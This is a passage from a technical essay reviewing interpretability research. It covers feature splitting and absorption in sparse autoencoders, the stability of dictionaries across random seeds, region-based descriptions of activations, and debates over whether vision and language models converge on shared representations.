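Researchers noticed the effects of this well before they had a theory for it. A small dictionary had an entry for base64, a way of writing computer files as plain text. Larger dictionaries for the same model replaced it with separate entries for digits in base64, letters in base64 and so on, an effect called *feature splitting*. Bussmann and colleagues give another example, in which entries for commas, full stops and question marks replace a general punctuation entry. They also cite a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger dictionary's entries stand for anything new.

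In *feature absorption*, the broad entry remains but doesn't respond to some of the cases it should cover. An entry for words starting with S doesn't respond to "short", because "short" has its own entry. Bussmann and colleagues found a clear case in a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary with 300 entries, one entry responded to "she", "girl", "Sue" and "Lily". In a dictionary with 1,000 entries, its counterpart didn't respond to "Lily", which had a separate entry.

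A small example shows why sparsity favors this. The first coordinate indicates whether a word starts with S, and the second indicates whether the word is "short". "Short" is at (1, 1), and every other S-word is at (1, 0). Ten of the 100 S-words in a text are "short".

| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Entry for S-words | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Entry for "short" | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
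| Amounts for "short" | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Amounts for other S-words | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Total amount over 100 words | 110 | 104.1 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, so training selects the one with the lower penalty, whose S entry does not activate on "short". Yet the network in this example represents the first letter of "short" as well as that of any other word.

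Dorrell shows more generally that in a dictionary that minimises L, one feature can't be active only when another is, unless the two point in the same direction. "Labrador" and "dog" therefore can't both appear in their natural form, and the dictionary has to split "dog" or leave it inactive for some dogs. Dorrell tested a published dictionary for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of features on text resembling the dictionary's training text. There were violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a feature for French loan words, rare in English, was active throughout French Wikipedia, including every time a certain grammatical feature was.

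A dictionary that lists breeds but lacks "dog" is therefore very weak evidence that the network lacks the category. This removes one apparent objection to claim 5, that human words mostly match the clusters. It also removes some apparent support, because a dictionary can produce narrow entries that nobody has a word for just because it has room for them.

### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether a dictionary lists the features a network really has. They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 entries on one part of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same activations in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

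They then paired the entries one to one so that paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder's directions and once with the decoder's, and counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner both times, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. 42% of entries were shared. For Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of 131,000 entries, 30% were shared. Even with nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the entries in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

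Some of the entries that failed to recur were still interpretable. Paulo and Belrose automatically generated a description of each entry and scored how well the description predicted where the entry would be active. One entry, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87 out of 1, although its similarity to its partner was only 0.10. On average, though, entries that recurred in more dictionaries scored higher.

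The 30% overlap depends heavily on how researchers train the dictionary, so it is not a fixed property of Llama. TopK dictionaries agreed less than those trained with the penalty on amounts. Earlier work on GPT-2, which used smaller dictionaries trained with that penalty, had reported more than 90% agreement. Longer training increased the overlap, but adding entries reduced it, which counts against the idea that bigger dictionaries would converge on a complete list. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the space, not an inventory of what the model uses.

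### Dictionaries with a hierarchy built in

Bussmann and colleagues responded to splitting and absorption with *Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after the Russian nesting dolls. They ordered the dictionary entries and trained the first few to rebuild every activation as well as possible without the rest, then a larger set that includes those few, and so on up to the full dictionary. The training loss includes the errors at every size.

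This changes the error calculation for "short". If only the S entry is available at the first stage, the squared error on "short" is 2 when the entry is inactive and 1 when it responds with an amount of 1, so staying inactive is no longer an advantage. In an artificial test with a known tree of features, an ordinary autoencoder's parent entry became inactive whenever one of its children was active, whereas the Matryoshka version recovered parents and children almost exactly. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka version greatly reduced absorption but made reconstruction slightly worse.

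Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy in more directly. Each entry has a parent and can be active only if its parent is. They found that this rule alone isn't enough to make the pair meaningful. In one dictionary, an entry for times such as "today" and "morning" had a supposed child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The parent was weakly active on those words for no apparent reason, so the pair satisfied the rule. They therefore also require the parent's direction to help rebuild the child's concept, and report that their dictionaries then contain many more sensible pairs than earlier designs.

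These designs show that splitting and absorption are not inevitable. They are weaker evidence that the network itself is organised as a tree, because the designers assumed a hierarchy before examining it. The artificial test is more informative because its tree was known beforehand, but it shows only that the method can find a tree where one exists.

### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that there is a true list of features to find. They assume that a model builds the vector for each text from at most K features out of a much larger stock of M. They prove that if the texts are varied enough to cover every combination of K features, no other dictionary can rebuild all the vectors exactly while using fewer features per text. A dictionary with fewer than M entries would have to use at least twice as many features for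 some texts. They call the features of the true dictionary *atomic*.

Real dictionaries are too small to hold every atom, and Peng and colleagues argue that the most common ones should be included. They imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". To describe a tree standing alone, this person needs both "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", so "tree" and "sidewalk" are better words. This is close to Yudkowsky's coding argument, except that his rule favors properties that occur together. In the atomic theory, a concept must sometimes occur without the others, because two atoms that always appeared together could not be told apart.

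Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using 90 million texts and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. About 70% of the entries in the 4,096-entry dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their entries. The shared percentage for *principal components*, the directions in which data vary most, was mostly zero and never above 15%.

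They also predicted that a parent feature lost to splitting would return in a large enough dictionary. An entry for words beginning with "a" did get worse at medium sizes and improve again at the largest. This effect disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many entries per text as the largest ones, so the splitting may have come mainly from too tight a limit. That would also explain how Peng and colleagues can find parent and child features side by side, which Dorrell's theory rules out. Dorrell's dictionaries are trained with a penalty on the total activation, whereas those of Peng and colleagues only limit the number of active entries, so a word like "short" can use two entries without penalty if the limit allows it.

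With more clusters, k-means on the same vectors only produced smaller ones, while larger dictionaries kept about as many broad features as smaller dictionaries and added narrow ones. This gives dictionaries an advantage in describing concepts, because a robin is both a bird and an animal, but k-means assigns each vector to only one cluster.

The 70% and Paulo and Belrose's 30% are less contradictory than they look, because the 70% concerns the entries of small dictionaries, which should be the most common features, while the 30% includes the rare entries of a very large one. If this explains the difference, common entries should recur most, and Peng and colleagues found that they do. Paulo and Belrose's results are mixed. Their most frequently active entries recurred in all nine dictionaries, but many entries that failed to recur were more active than typical shared ones.

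The evidence for hierarchy is also weaker than the evidence for persistence. Peng and colleagues extracted 114,762 parent–child pairs from one dictionary, including a chain from music to jazz to John Coltrane. They identified the pairs from correlations between activations, and the case of "Republican" as a child of "morning" shows the risk of relying on activations alone.

### What a dictionary could find, and what training finds

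Even a perfect dictionary might not have one entry per concept. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of examples and ask which sets an autoencoder's entries can pick out. Without a TopK limit, an entry is active on one side of a flat boundary. If animals lie along a line by size, one entry can pick out the large ones. Picking out the medium ones takes two entries that are both active only for medium animals, one active above a lower limit and the other below an upper limit. No set of entries that must all be active can pick out just the small and large animals, because it would always include the medium ones too.

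A group of entries can separate a concept from everything else only if no non-member lies between the concept's members. This is Gärdenfors's convexity condition, applied here to what the dictionary can isolate. "A dog other than a labrador" is therefore hard to isolate if labradors lie in the middle of the dogs. Zhang and colleagues add that an entry responding to both tigers and cars is mixed only relative to human vocabulary, since the model may treat those examples as one group.

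Their theorems show which dictionary entries could exist, but not which ones training will find. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested what training finds on artificial data with 256 known features squeezed into 64 dimensions. None of 200 autoencoders recovered all the features. Only 0.42% of the features had a matching entry at a cosine of 0.95 or more. The autoencoders still rebuilt the data almost perfectly, but with codes roughly 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. In the one setting where it was tried, training for twice as long made almost no difference.

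This result is severe but perhaps not typical, because Plascencia used the simplest design, without the improvements researchers have since added, and a strict standard for a match. Still, it shows that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the right parts have been found, even when they exist.

### Fitting regions to the activations

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, go back towards clusters, using an old statistical model called a *mixture of factor analysers*. It describes an activation in region k as

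x = μ_k + W_k z + noise.

The vector μ_k is the centre of the region. The columns of W_k are the few directions in which activations in that region mostly vary, and z says how far x lies along each of them. Every region is a Gaussian cloud, densest at its centre and stretched along its own directions. The model gives x the overall density

p(x) = Σ π_k N(x; μ_k, W_kW_kᵀ + Ψ),

where π_k is the share of activations in region k, N is the Gaussian density, and Ψ records the size of the noise in each dimension. Training makes the observed activations as probable as possible. K-means would say only that a word is in the region for films. This model can add that within the region it leans towards fantasy or detective stories.

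Shafran and colleagues fitted 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each with ten directions, to two layers of Gemma-2-2B and two of Llama-3.1-8B. Each fit used 100 million activations and started from k-means centres. Some regions were broad, such as one for film genres, and others were narrow, such as one for the word "National". In the "National" region, one direction led towards "League" and "Hockey" and another towards "Commission" and "Congress".

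They tested the regions in two ways. The first was *localisation*, finding the part of an activation that holds a particular piece of information. If researchers swap the part that holds a city's continent, for example, the model should change its answer about the continent and keep its other answers. The last task in the table concerns the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. The final column shows results for a method that learns from labelled examples where to look.

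| Model and task | Sparse autoencoder | Regions | Method with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, continent | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma, language | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma, country | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma, answer position | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama, continent | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama, language | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
| Llama, country | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama, answer position | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

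The regions scored higher than the autoencoders every time. The comparison may favor the regions somewhat, because Shafran and colleagues fitted them to the benchmark's own training examples and took the other scores from earlier published work.

A further test on Gemma used only the centres and ignored variation within regions. The scores for continent, language and country were almost unchanged, at 86, 64 and 59, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. The network seems to encode a city's location mostly by which region its activation falls in, and an answer's position by direction within a region. So the same network appears to use both kinds of description, for different kinds of information.

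In the second test, which was of steering, Shafran and colleagues gave each model the opening "I think that" and either moved its activation part of the way towards a region's centre or added an autoencoder's direction to it. Another model rated the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the intended concept. The median score for the regions was about double the autoencoders' score on Gemma and about a third higher on Llama, with one Llama layer as an exception. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

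Steering towards a centre keeps an activation near real ones, but it also overwrites whatever else the activation contained. An opening as empty as "I think that" contains little to overwrite. The result is good evidence that the centres are meaningful to the model, but weaker evidence that a region isolates one concept.

### Tokens in one model, topics in the other

As the number of regions grew, Gemma's regions increasingly followed particular *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Llama's mostly followed topics, even with 32,000 regions. Shafran and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to differences in design, such as how each model rescales its activations.

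This is weaker evidence than it seems against claim 4, that different learners find the same clusters, because regions follow whatever varies most. K-means does the same when it sorts French and English words by language instead of meaning. Gemma may likewise represent topics well, but its representations may vary more by token than by topic. The finding does show that two models can differ in what counts as near, which is a problem for identifying their concepts by clustering alone.

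Human concepts also didn't correspond neatly to single regions. Happiness and surprise had separate regions that lay close together in a wider neighbourhood of emotions. Shafran and colleagues took 670 regions from the fits with 8,000 and had a language model judge whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one neighbour shared the theme for 61% of the regions, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. A word like "emotion" may therefore match a group of regions, much as *bird* covers the separate clusters of robins and sparrows on Yudkowsky's map. This is consistent with the cluster view, but it also makes claim 5 easier to satisfy, since researchers can combine regions until they match a word.

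### Whether the tool, the network or the concept is unstable

Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries disagree even though they describe the same network, so the network can't be the cause of the difference. When dictionaries for two different networks disagree, much of that disagreement would therefore appear with only one network. It suggests that the networks have different concepts only if it is greater than the disagreement between dictionaries for a single network.

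The tool clearly causes some of this. The sparsity penalty leads to absorption, which nested training reduces, and Plascencia's autoencoders missed features that were certainly there. But an unstable dictionary could also mean that the concept has no natural units. Llama's weekday activations form seven well-separated groups, so any reasonable method ought to find seven. Animal sizes are spread evenly along a line, so two runs could divide them in different places and do equally well. Paulo and Belrose similarly suggest that different seeds may break a curved feature into straight pieces in different ways.

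Checking which entries recur could separate these explanations. If the concepts are the cause, entries for sharply separated things like weekdays should recur much more often than entries for properties that vary smoothly. If training is the cause, entries for sharply separated things should often fail to recur too. The first result would favour the cluster view, provided that most ordinary concepts are sharply separated.

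### A good fit does not show gaps

A good dictionary or a good set of regions does not establish claim 1, that the data contain dense clusters with gaps between them. *Minimalistic Unsupervised Learning with the Sparse Manifold Transform* (2022) notes that when data are spread evenly, simply sampling centres evenly from the data is enough to approximate them well. For example, ten evenly spaced centres account for 99% of the variation in numbers spread evenly from 0 to 100, even though those numbers have no gaps between clusters.

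Gaussian regions have the same weakness, because a mixture model can fit the data perfectly whether or not the data form separate clusters. For example, if two equal one-dimensional Gaussians have centres 1.5 standard deviations apart, their combined density is about 14% higher halfway between the centres than at either one, so the data are densest at the border between the two supposed clusters. If the centres are four standard deviations apart, the halfway point is only about a quarter as dense as the centres, and the Gaussians are real clusters in Yudkowsky's sense.

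Dictionaries can create a division too. Dorrell shows that if a single smoothly varying property is above its minimum in more than half of the data, the best dictionary has two opposite entries for it that meet at the median. If animal sizes were evenly spread, the dictionary would have one entry for "large" and another for "small", and a researcher reading the examples would find two sensible categories.

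The regions' positions also depend on how the fitting starts. In Shafran and colleagues' comparison, the average distance between centres was 72 when training began from random positions, 108 when it began from k-means and 144 when it began from randomly chosen activations. These differences could arise even if there were clear gaps between clusters, because training can get stuck in a poor solution, but they are a reason not to treat any one set of regions as a property of the network itself. Finding gaps requires counting the activations that lie between neighbouring centres, as Gupta and colleagues did for the days of the week.

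## Whether separately trained networks agree on what is near what

Researchers can compare two networks without dictionaries by showing both the same items and checking whether the same items end up close together. This is the most direct test of claim 4, that different learners find the same clusters, especially when one network learned from pictures and the other from text.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

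Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging, as they improve, on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. In this analogy, the shadows are pictures and sentences, which are produced by events in the world.

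Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, so fewer are available to general-purpose networks. Larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if there is one. And training favours simple solutions, so two large networks are less likely to solve the same problem in different complicated ways.

These are reasons for networks to become alike, but they don't establish what the networks would converge on. To work that out, Huh and colleagues use pointwise mutual information (PMI), the quantity behind word2vec. When a network learns to tell pairs of observations made close together in time from random pairs, the best dot product between its representations of two observations is their PMI plus a constant. If every event in the world has exactly one picture and one description, two pictures occur together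 as often as their descriptions do. A picture network and a text network would then be trained toward the same table of PMI values, which is also the table for the events themselves.

This fails if the match isn't one-to-one. For example, if captions call both robins and sparrows "bird", the text table has one row where the picture table has two. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and add that no picture conveys a belief in free speech. They expect networks to agree only to the extent that their inputs share information.

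*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks arrive at similar semantic structure but rejects the Platonic reading. It objects that the one-to-one assumption makes the tables identical from the start, and that a set of statistics is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it. The first objection is more serious. The second seems mostly about wording, since networks could still converge on representations that carry those statistics. Landau and Keren also distinguish a modest reading of the hypothesis, on which networks come to share a model of their observations, from a stronger one, on which they recover the structure of reality. The modest reading is enough for claim 4.

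Huh and colleagues tested the argument on colours, which is also where Yudkowsky's essay begins. They counted how often colours occur near each other in small photographs and used the pointwise mutual information (PMI) to lay the colours out in a space. The layout roughly matched those found in language models and human perception. Pixels and text therefore roughly agree on which colours are near each other, but this isn't agreement about clusters, because colours shade into one another.

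### Counting shared neighbours

Two networks usually have vectors of different lengths, with unrelated axes. To compare them, Huh and colleagues used a *mutual nearest-neighbour score*. For each item, they found the k nearest other items in each network, counted how many were on both lists, and divided by k. The score is the average over all items.

For example, a picture network might place six animals along a line, with the robin at 0, sparrow at 1, eagle at 3, penguin at 8, seal at 9 and otter at 11. A text network puts the first three in the same places but has the penguin at 5, the seal at 11 and the otter at 12. With k = 2, the lists are:

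| Animal | Nearest two, pictures | Nearest two, text | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | sparrow, eagle | sparrow, eagle | 1 |
| Sparrow | robin, eagle | robin, eagle | 1 |
| Eagle | sparrow, robin | sparrow, penguin | 0.5 |
| Penguin | seal, otter | eagle, sparrow | 0 |
| Seal | penguin, otter | otter, penguin | 1 |
| Otter | seal, penguin | seal, penguin | 1 |

The score is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Two unrelated networks would average k/(n − 1) for n items, which is 0.4 here, so 0.75 indicates less agreement than it seems to.

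The score ignores how far apart the items are. If the penguin, seal and otter were 100 units farther away in the picture network, every list would stay the same, although the gap between the two groups would be 105 instead of 5. Two networks could also score a perfect 1 on shades of colour spread evenly around a wheel, which form no clusters. Shared neighbours are therefore evidence for claim 4 but not for claim 1, that the data contain dense clusters.

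The first test gave 1,024 Wikipedia pictures to vision models and their captions to language models, with k = 10 and a chance level of about 0.01. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with the vision models, including DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Agreement was even higher for CLIP, which learned from captions, but it fell after CLIP was trained further to classify ImageNet photographs. That fits with neural collapse, in which the arrangement comes from the labels.

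The highest score between pictures and text was only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this and a perfect score is noise or real disagreement. More detailed captions raised the score, so at least part of the gap comes from details missing from short captions.

### Agreement by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, asked how much of the reported agreement would appear between unrelated networks. Besides neighbour scores, they examined measures that compare whole spaces. The best known is *centred kernel alignment* (CKA). For each network, CKA subtracts the average vector from every item's vector and makes a table of the dot products between all pairs of items. It then treats the two networks' tables as long lists and takes the cosine similarity between them.

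CKA rises with a network's width for a reason other than learning. In a space with many dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly at right angles, so any two networks' tables look alike, with large numbers on the diagonal, where each item is compared with itself, and small ones elsewhere. If n items spread evenly over d dimensions in both networks, the average CKA for randomly paired items is d/(n − 1). With 1,024 items, that is 0.05 for 50 dimensions and 0.49 for 500. The chance level of the neighbour score is 0.01 in both cases.

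Depth has a similar effect. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the best match. If one network has 32 layers and the other has 24, that makes 768 comparisons. The highest of 768 independent chance scores would be about three standard deviations above the average. The effect is smaller in practice because neighbouring layers are similar, but deeper networks still tend to get higher scores by chance.

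Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the captions among the pictures and repeating the entire calculation, including the search for the best layers. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. A raw score s then becomes (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if that is negative. A narrow pair of networks with a raw score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.10 gets 0.33, while a wide pair with a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50 gets 0.20.

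Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same 1,024 items as Huh and colleagues. The correlation between CKA and the language model's capability weakened from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after calibration. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are near which, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, after Plato's student.

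### A larger pool

In a pool of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbour may not be very similar to it. For example, a picture of a car might be closest to the only other car in the pool. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) therefore repeated the comparison with up to 15 million items from the web. In the larger pool, a vision model can find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so the two models choose different items even though both choices are reasonable.

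For DINOv2 and a language model called OpenLLaMA, the score at k = 10 fell from 0.135 in a pool of 1,024 items to 0.008 in a pool of 15 million. Pairs of networks of the same type, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger pools. When k was set to 1% of the pool's size, the score for pictures and text stayed stable. Koepke and colleagues found similar patterns for text with video and text with audio, in pools of up to 100,000 items.

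An artificial example shows why a fall like this suggests coarse agreement. Two networks sort items into the same 100 equal categories but arrange the members of each category independently. In a pool of 1,000, each category has ten members, so an item's ten nearest neighbours include the other nine in both networks, and the score is at least 0.9. In a pool of a million, each category has 10,000 members, so the two lists of ten neighbours rarely overlap, and the score falls to 0.001. If k, the number of neighbours compared, is instead set to 1% of the pool, the score stays near 1.

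In this case, with 100 categories, the score in the large pool is 100 times chance, so even a large multiple of chance is compatible with purely coarse agreement. Koepke and colleagues put the real score at about 800 times chance for 15 million items, but their own formula for chance, k/n, gives about 12,000 times, and 800 would fit a pool of one million. By the reasoning above, a score of 12,000 times chance would require 12,000 shared categories, which is too many to call the agreement coarse. However, they also report that the matches remaining in the largest pools were mostly near-duplicates, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently. A small share of items with near-duplicates could produce the whole score.

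They looked at the finer structure more directly with 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs and long machine-written captions. Their main measure here was the rank correlation between two networks' lists of distances. This table gives the agreement between pictures and text as a percentage of the agreement between two vision models:

| Distances compared | Percentage of vision–vision agreement |
|---|---|
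| Between class averages | 84% |
| Between images in the same class | 77–85% |
| Between all pairs of images | 51–58% |

Koepke and colleagues summarise their findings as shared broad categories without fine-grained alignment. The second row doesn't quite fit that summary, because the order within a class is shared about as well as the layout of the classes, when each is compared with the agreement between two vision models. The poor result comes from comparing all pairs of images, and only about one pair in a thousand is from the same class. So the networks roughly agree on where dogs lie relative to trucks, and on which dogs are alike, but agree much less on how far one particular dog is from one particular truck.

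Missing detail in the captions explains some of the gap. Longer captions improved agreement, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words, when agreement was still well below that between two vision models.

The trend towards greater agreement also weakened. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models, including recent ones, on the original 1,024 items. Newer models that were better at reasoning and general knowledge agreed with DINOv2 less than the old trend line predicted, and the newer models' average agreement was a better predictor than the line. The trend partly continued on two older measures of language skill.

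### Neighbours, trees and distances

Gröger and colleagues had compared neighbour lists, which are local and ignore distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) pointed out that either difference could explain the contrast in results. Separating the two explanations required a measure that covers the whole space but ignores distances.

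They chose the *minimum spanning tree*, the shortest set of links that connects every item to every other, directly or through intermediate items. A tree for n items has n − 1 links. For the six animals in the picture network, the tree links each animal to the next along the line, and the link from eagle to penguin joins the two groups. The score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common.

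All 204 pairs of models shared more links than chance would predict, and agreement generally rose with model size. The tree scores ranked the pairs in almost the same order as the neighbour scores, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

You and colleagues then added distances, by giving each shared link a weight of

exp(−|log d₁ − log d₂|/τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling and a smaller τ is stricter. (This τ is unrelated to the calibration threshold.) The last two columns show how much of the original agreement remained:

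| τ | Weight if lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour agreement kept | Tree agreement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some loss is inevitable because no two lengths match exactly. The first two rows are roughly what typical mismatches of 10–17% would produce. Mismatches of that size are enough to change the lists, because an item's tenth and eleventh nearest neighbours often differ in distance by only a few percent. Larger models also lost most of their advantage as the standard became stricter, which is more telling because it suggests that scale improves agreement about links much more than agreement about lengths.

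However, the tree captures less global structure than it seems to. Shi, Han and colleagues point out in *From Plato to Aristotle* (October 2026) that every minimum spanning tree contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In their vision–language pairs, about 88% of the shared links were of this kind, so the tree score mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1. The remaining links, which join separate groups, agreed more than chance in nearly all pairs, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that this agreement grows with model size. These are the links that matter for how clusters are arranged, so the evidence that networks converge on that arrangement is still thin.

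They also offer an explanation for why networks might agree on the ranking of distances but not on their values. In a simplified model, they prove that two standard training objectives produce this result. One objective recovers the true squared distance D, and the other turns it into 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a setting of the first objective. With t = 0.5, two pairs of points with squared distances of 0.5 and 4 end up with squared distances of 0.79 and 1.96. In ordinary distance, the second pair goes from being about 2.8 times as far apart as the first to about 1.6 times, so the same clusters have a less obvious gap between them.

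If this were the whole explanation, bending one network's distances to match the other's would remove the disagreement. Shi and colleagues tried this with real vision and language models. After a simple rescaling and shift, the best bend accounted for only about another 0.1% of the mismatch. Real networks therefore differ in which pairs they place farther apart, as well as in how much farther.

### Whether calibration removes too much

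Shi and colleagues also question the calibration that reduced the trend in CKA. Its threshold comes from the best match over all layers of the shuffled data. The layer with the highest chance level tends to set that threshold, but the best real match may be in a different layer. In the earlier example, the wide pair had a raw score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.50. If the 0.60 came from layers whose own threshold is only 0.05, calibrating those layers alone would give 0.58 instead of 0.20, and the wide pair would then score higher than the narrow one.

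They measured how CKA changed with model size in four families of language models. Their measure of this change is 1 if every larger model agreed more with the vision models, and −1 if every larger model agreed less.

| Family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

In the first three families, the highest chance level grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia the raw score grew faster, and the trend remained. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the calibrated trend in each of the four families had the same sign as before. They conclude that convergence across the whole space is still an open question. That seems fair, although LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few to establish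 a trend in either direction.

Another of their results is more troubling because it affects neighbour scores too. Huh and colleagues had limited extreme values in the activations before comparing them. With that step, the BLOOMZ trends at middle depth were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for the neighbour score. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. At least in this family, whether larger models agree more with vision models depends on how researchers treat a few unusually large activation values.

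Shi and colleagues think the whole dispute comes from using different standards of agreement. If networks agree on all distances, they also agree on the order of those distances, and therefore on every list of neighbours, but the reverse implications don't hold. The Platonic hypothesis is close to a claim that networks agree on all distances, while the evidence for it concerns lists of neighbours. Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in agreement in large pools at least partly to this difference in standards, since ten neighbours cover a much smaller region when the pool is bigger. Koepke and colleagues would accept that description, because they set out to test smaller regions.

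### Networks that have learned nothing

Shuffling shows how alike two networks would look if their representations were unrelated, but measuring how alike they would look if neither had learned anything requires untrained networks. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 14 trained language models with one another, then compared copies of them with random weights in the same way. They used 800 questions on mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions.

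The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones. Their average CKA was 0.864, against 0.612, and their neighbour scores were 0.592, against 0.435. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity between language models comes from their shared design, and that training makes them less alike.

A likely reason is that a random network still preserves some of the similarity in its input. Two questions with nearly the same wording will produce similar activations in almost any network, trained or not. Shuffling can't detect this, because both networks are responding to the same text. The problem should be much smaller for pictures and captions, since a random network has no obvious way to relate the pixels in a picture of a robin to the letters of its name. This is another reason to give more weight to comparisons between pictures and text than to comparisons between language models.

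The trained models were also more alike on questions that most of them got wrong (CKA of 0.897) than on questions that most got right (0.830). If networks agreed because they had all found the truth, they should be more alike on the questions they got right. This was the case for mathematics, perhaps because there are fewer ways to do a sum correctly. These scores come from groups of about 200 questions. Using fewer questions raises the chance level of CKA, which may be why the scores are so much higher than the 0.612 for all 800. The groups are similar in size, so comparing them is still reasonable.

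### Shared directions and translation

Two networks can have the same information and still disagree about which words are nearest to each other. In the earlier example with one direction for birds and another for French, the French word for "robin" was at (1, 2), the French word for "table" at (0, 2), "eagle" at (1, 0) and the English "table" at (0, 0). A second network might triple the first coordinate and halve the second, giving (3, 1), (0, 1), (3, 0) and (0, 0). Each word's nearest neighbour would then change from the other word in the same language to the other word for the same kind of thing. The mutual nearest-neighbour score with k = 1 is therefore zero, even though a linear map converts one network's coordinates exactly into the other's.

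On one account, this kind of linear structure is what networks share. Usama and Chang cite a theory by Jiang and colleagues (2024) that predicting the next word encourages a network to represent concepts along directions. If two networks have directions for the same concepts, a linear map can translate between them even if the distances between concepts differ. Huh and colleagues describe several cases where such a map worked. In one, a single linear map from a vision model into a language model let the combined system write good captions and answer questions about pictures.

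Shi and colleagues explain why the distances could differ between networks. A network whose last step is linear can stretch its representation in any reversible way, as long as that step undoes the stretching. They trained pairs of small linear networks to reproduce their input, giving the two networks in each pair different random starting weights and training samples. Without weight decay, a penalty on large weights, none of the 48 pairs met their standard for agreement on neighbours or distances, however much data they used. With the penalty, pairs agreed reliably from about 4,000 examples. Larger image networks partly departed from this pattern, since they agreed on neighbours even without the penalty when trained on the larger training set.

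Fitting a linear map normally requires matched examples, such as pictures with their captions. Huh and colleagues predicted that if representations converge, researchers should be able to translate between them without such examples. Jha and colleagues (2025) have since done this with embeddings. They relied on *cycle consistency*, which requires that translating a vector into the other space and back returns the original. Methods like this also require the translated vectors, as a group, to resemble the other network's own vectors.

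Translation is possible only if the points have a distinctive shape. Three points at distances 3, 4 and 5 from one another can be matched without labels to three others at distances 6, 8 and 10, because only one pairing keeps the distances in proportion. Two equilateral triangles can be matched in six ways, and you can't tell from the distances which pairing is right. A cloud of points that looked the same from every side would be impossible to translate, so successful translation is good evidence that two networks share a particular uneven arrangement. That result fits the cluster view better than a high neighbour score, which perfectly even data can also produce, though an uneven arrangement need not consist of clusters.

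Koepke and colleagues caution that results of this kind come from restricted settings and don't extend to real collections of pictures and text. For instance, one method for matching pictures to words without examples worked on collections with only about 100 categories. With so few categories, the method may need only agreement on the broad layout.

### One thingspace or several

The cluster view predicts much of this pattern. If the world contains dense groups with gaps between them, networks should agree on which group an item belongs to, because small errors in distance won't move it across a gap. Within a group, small errors change which neighbors are nearest. Agreement should be strongest on broad categories and weaken as the comparisons get finer.

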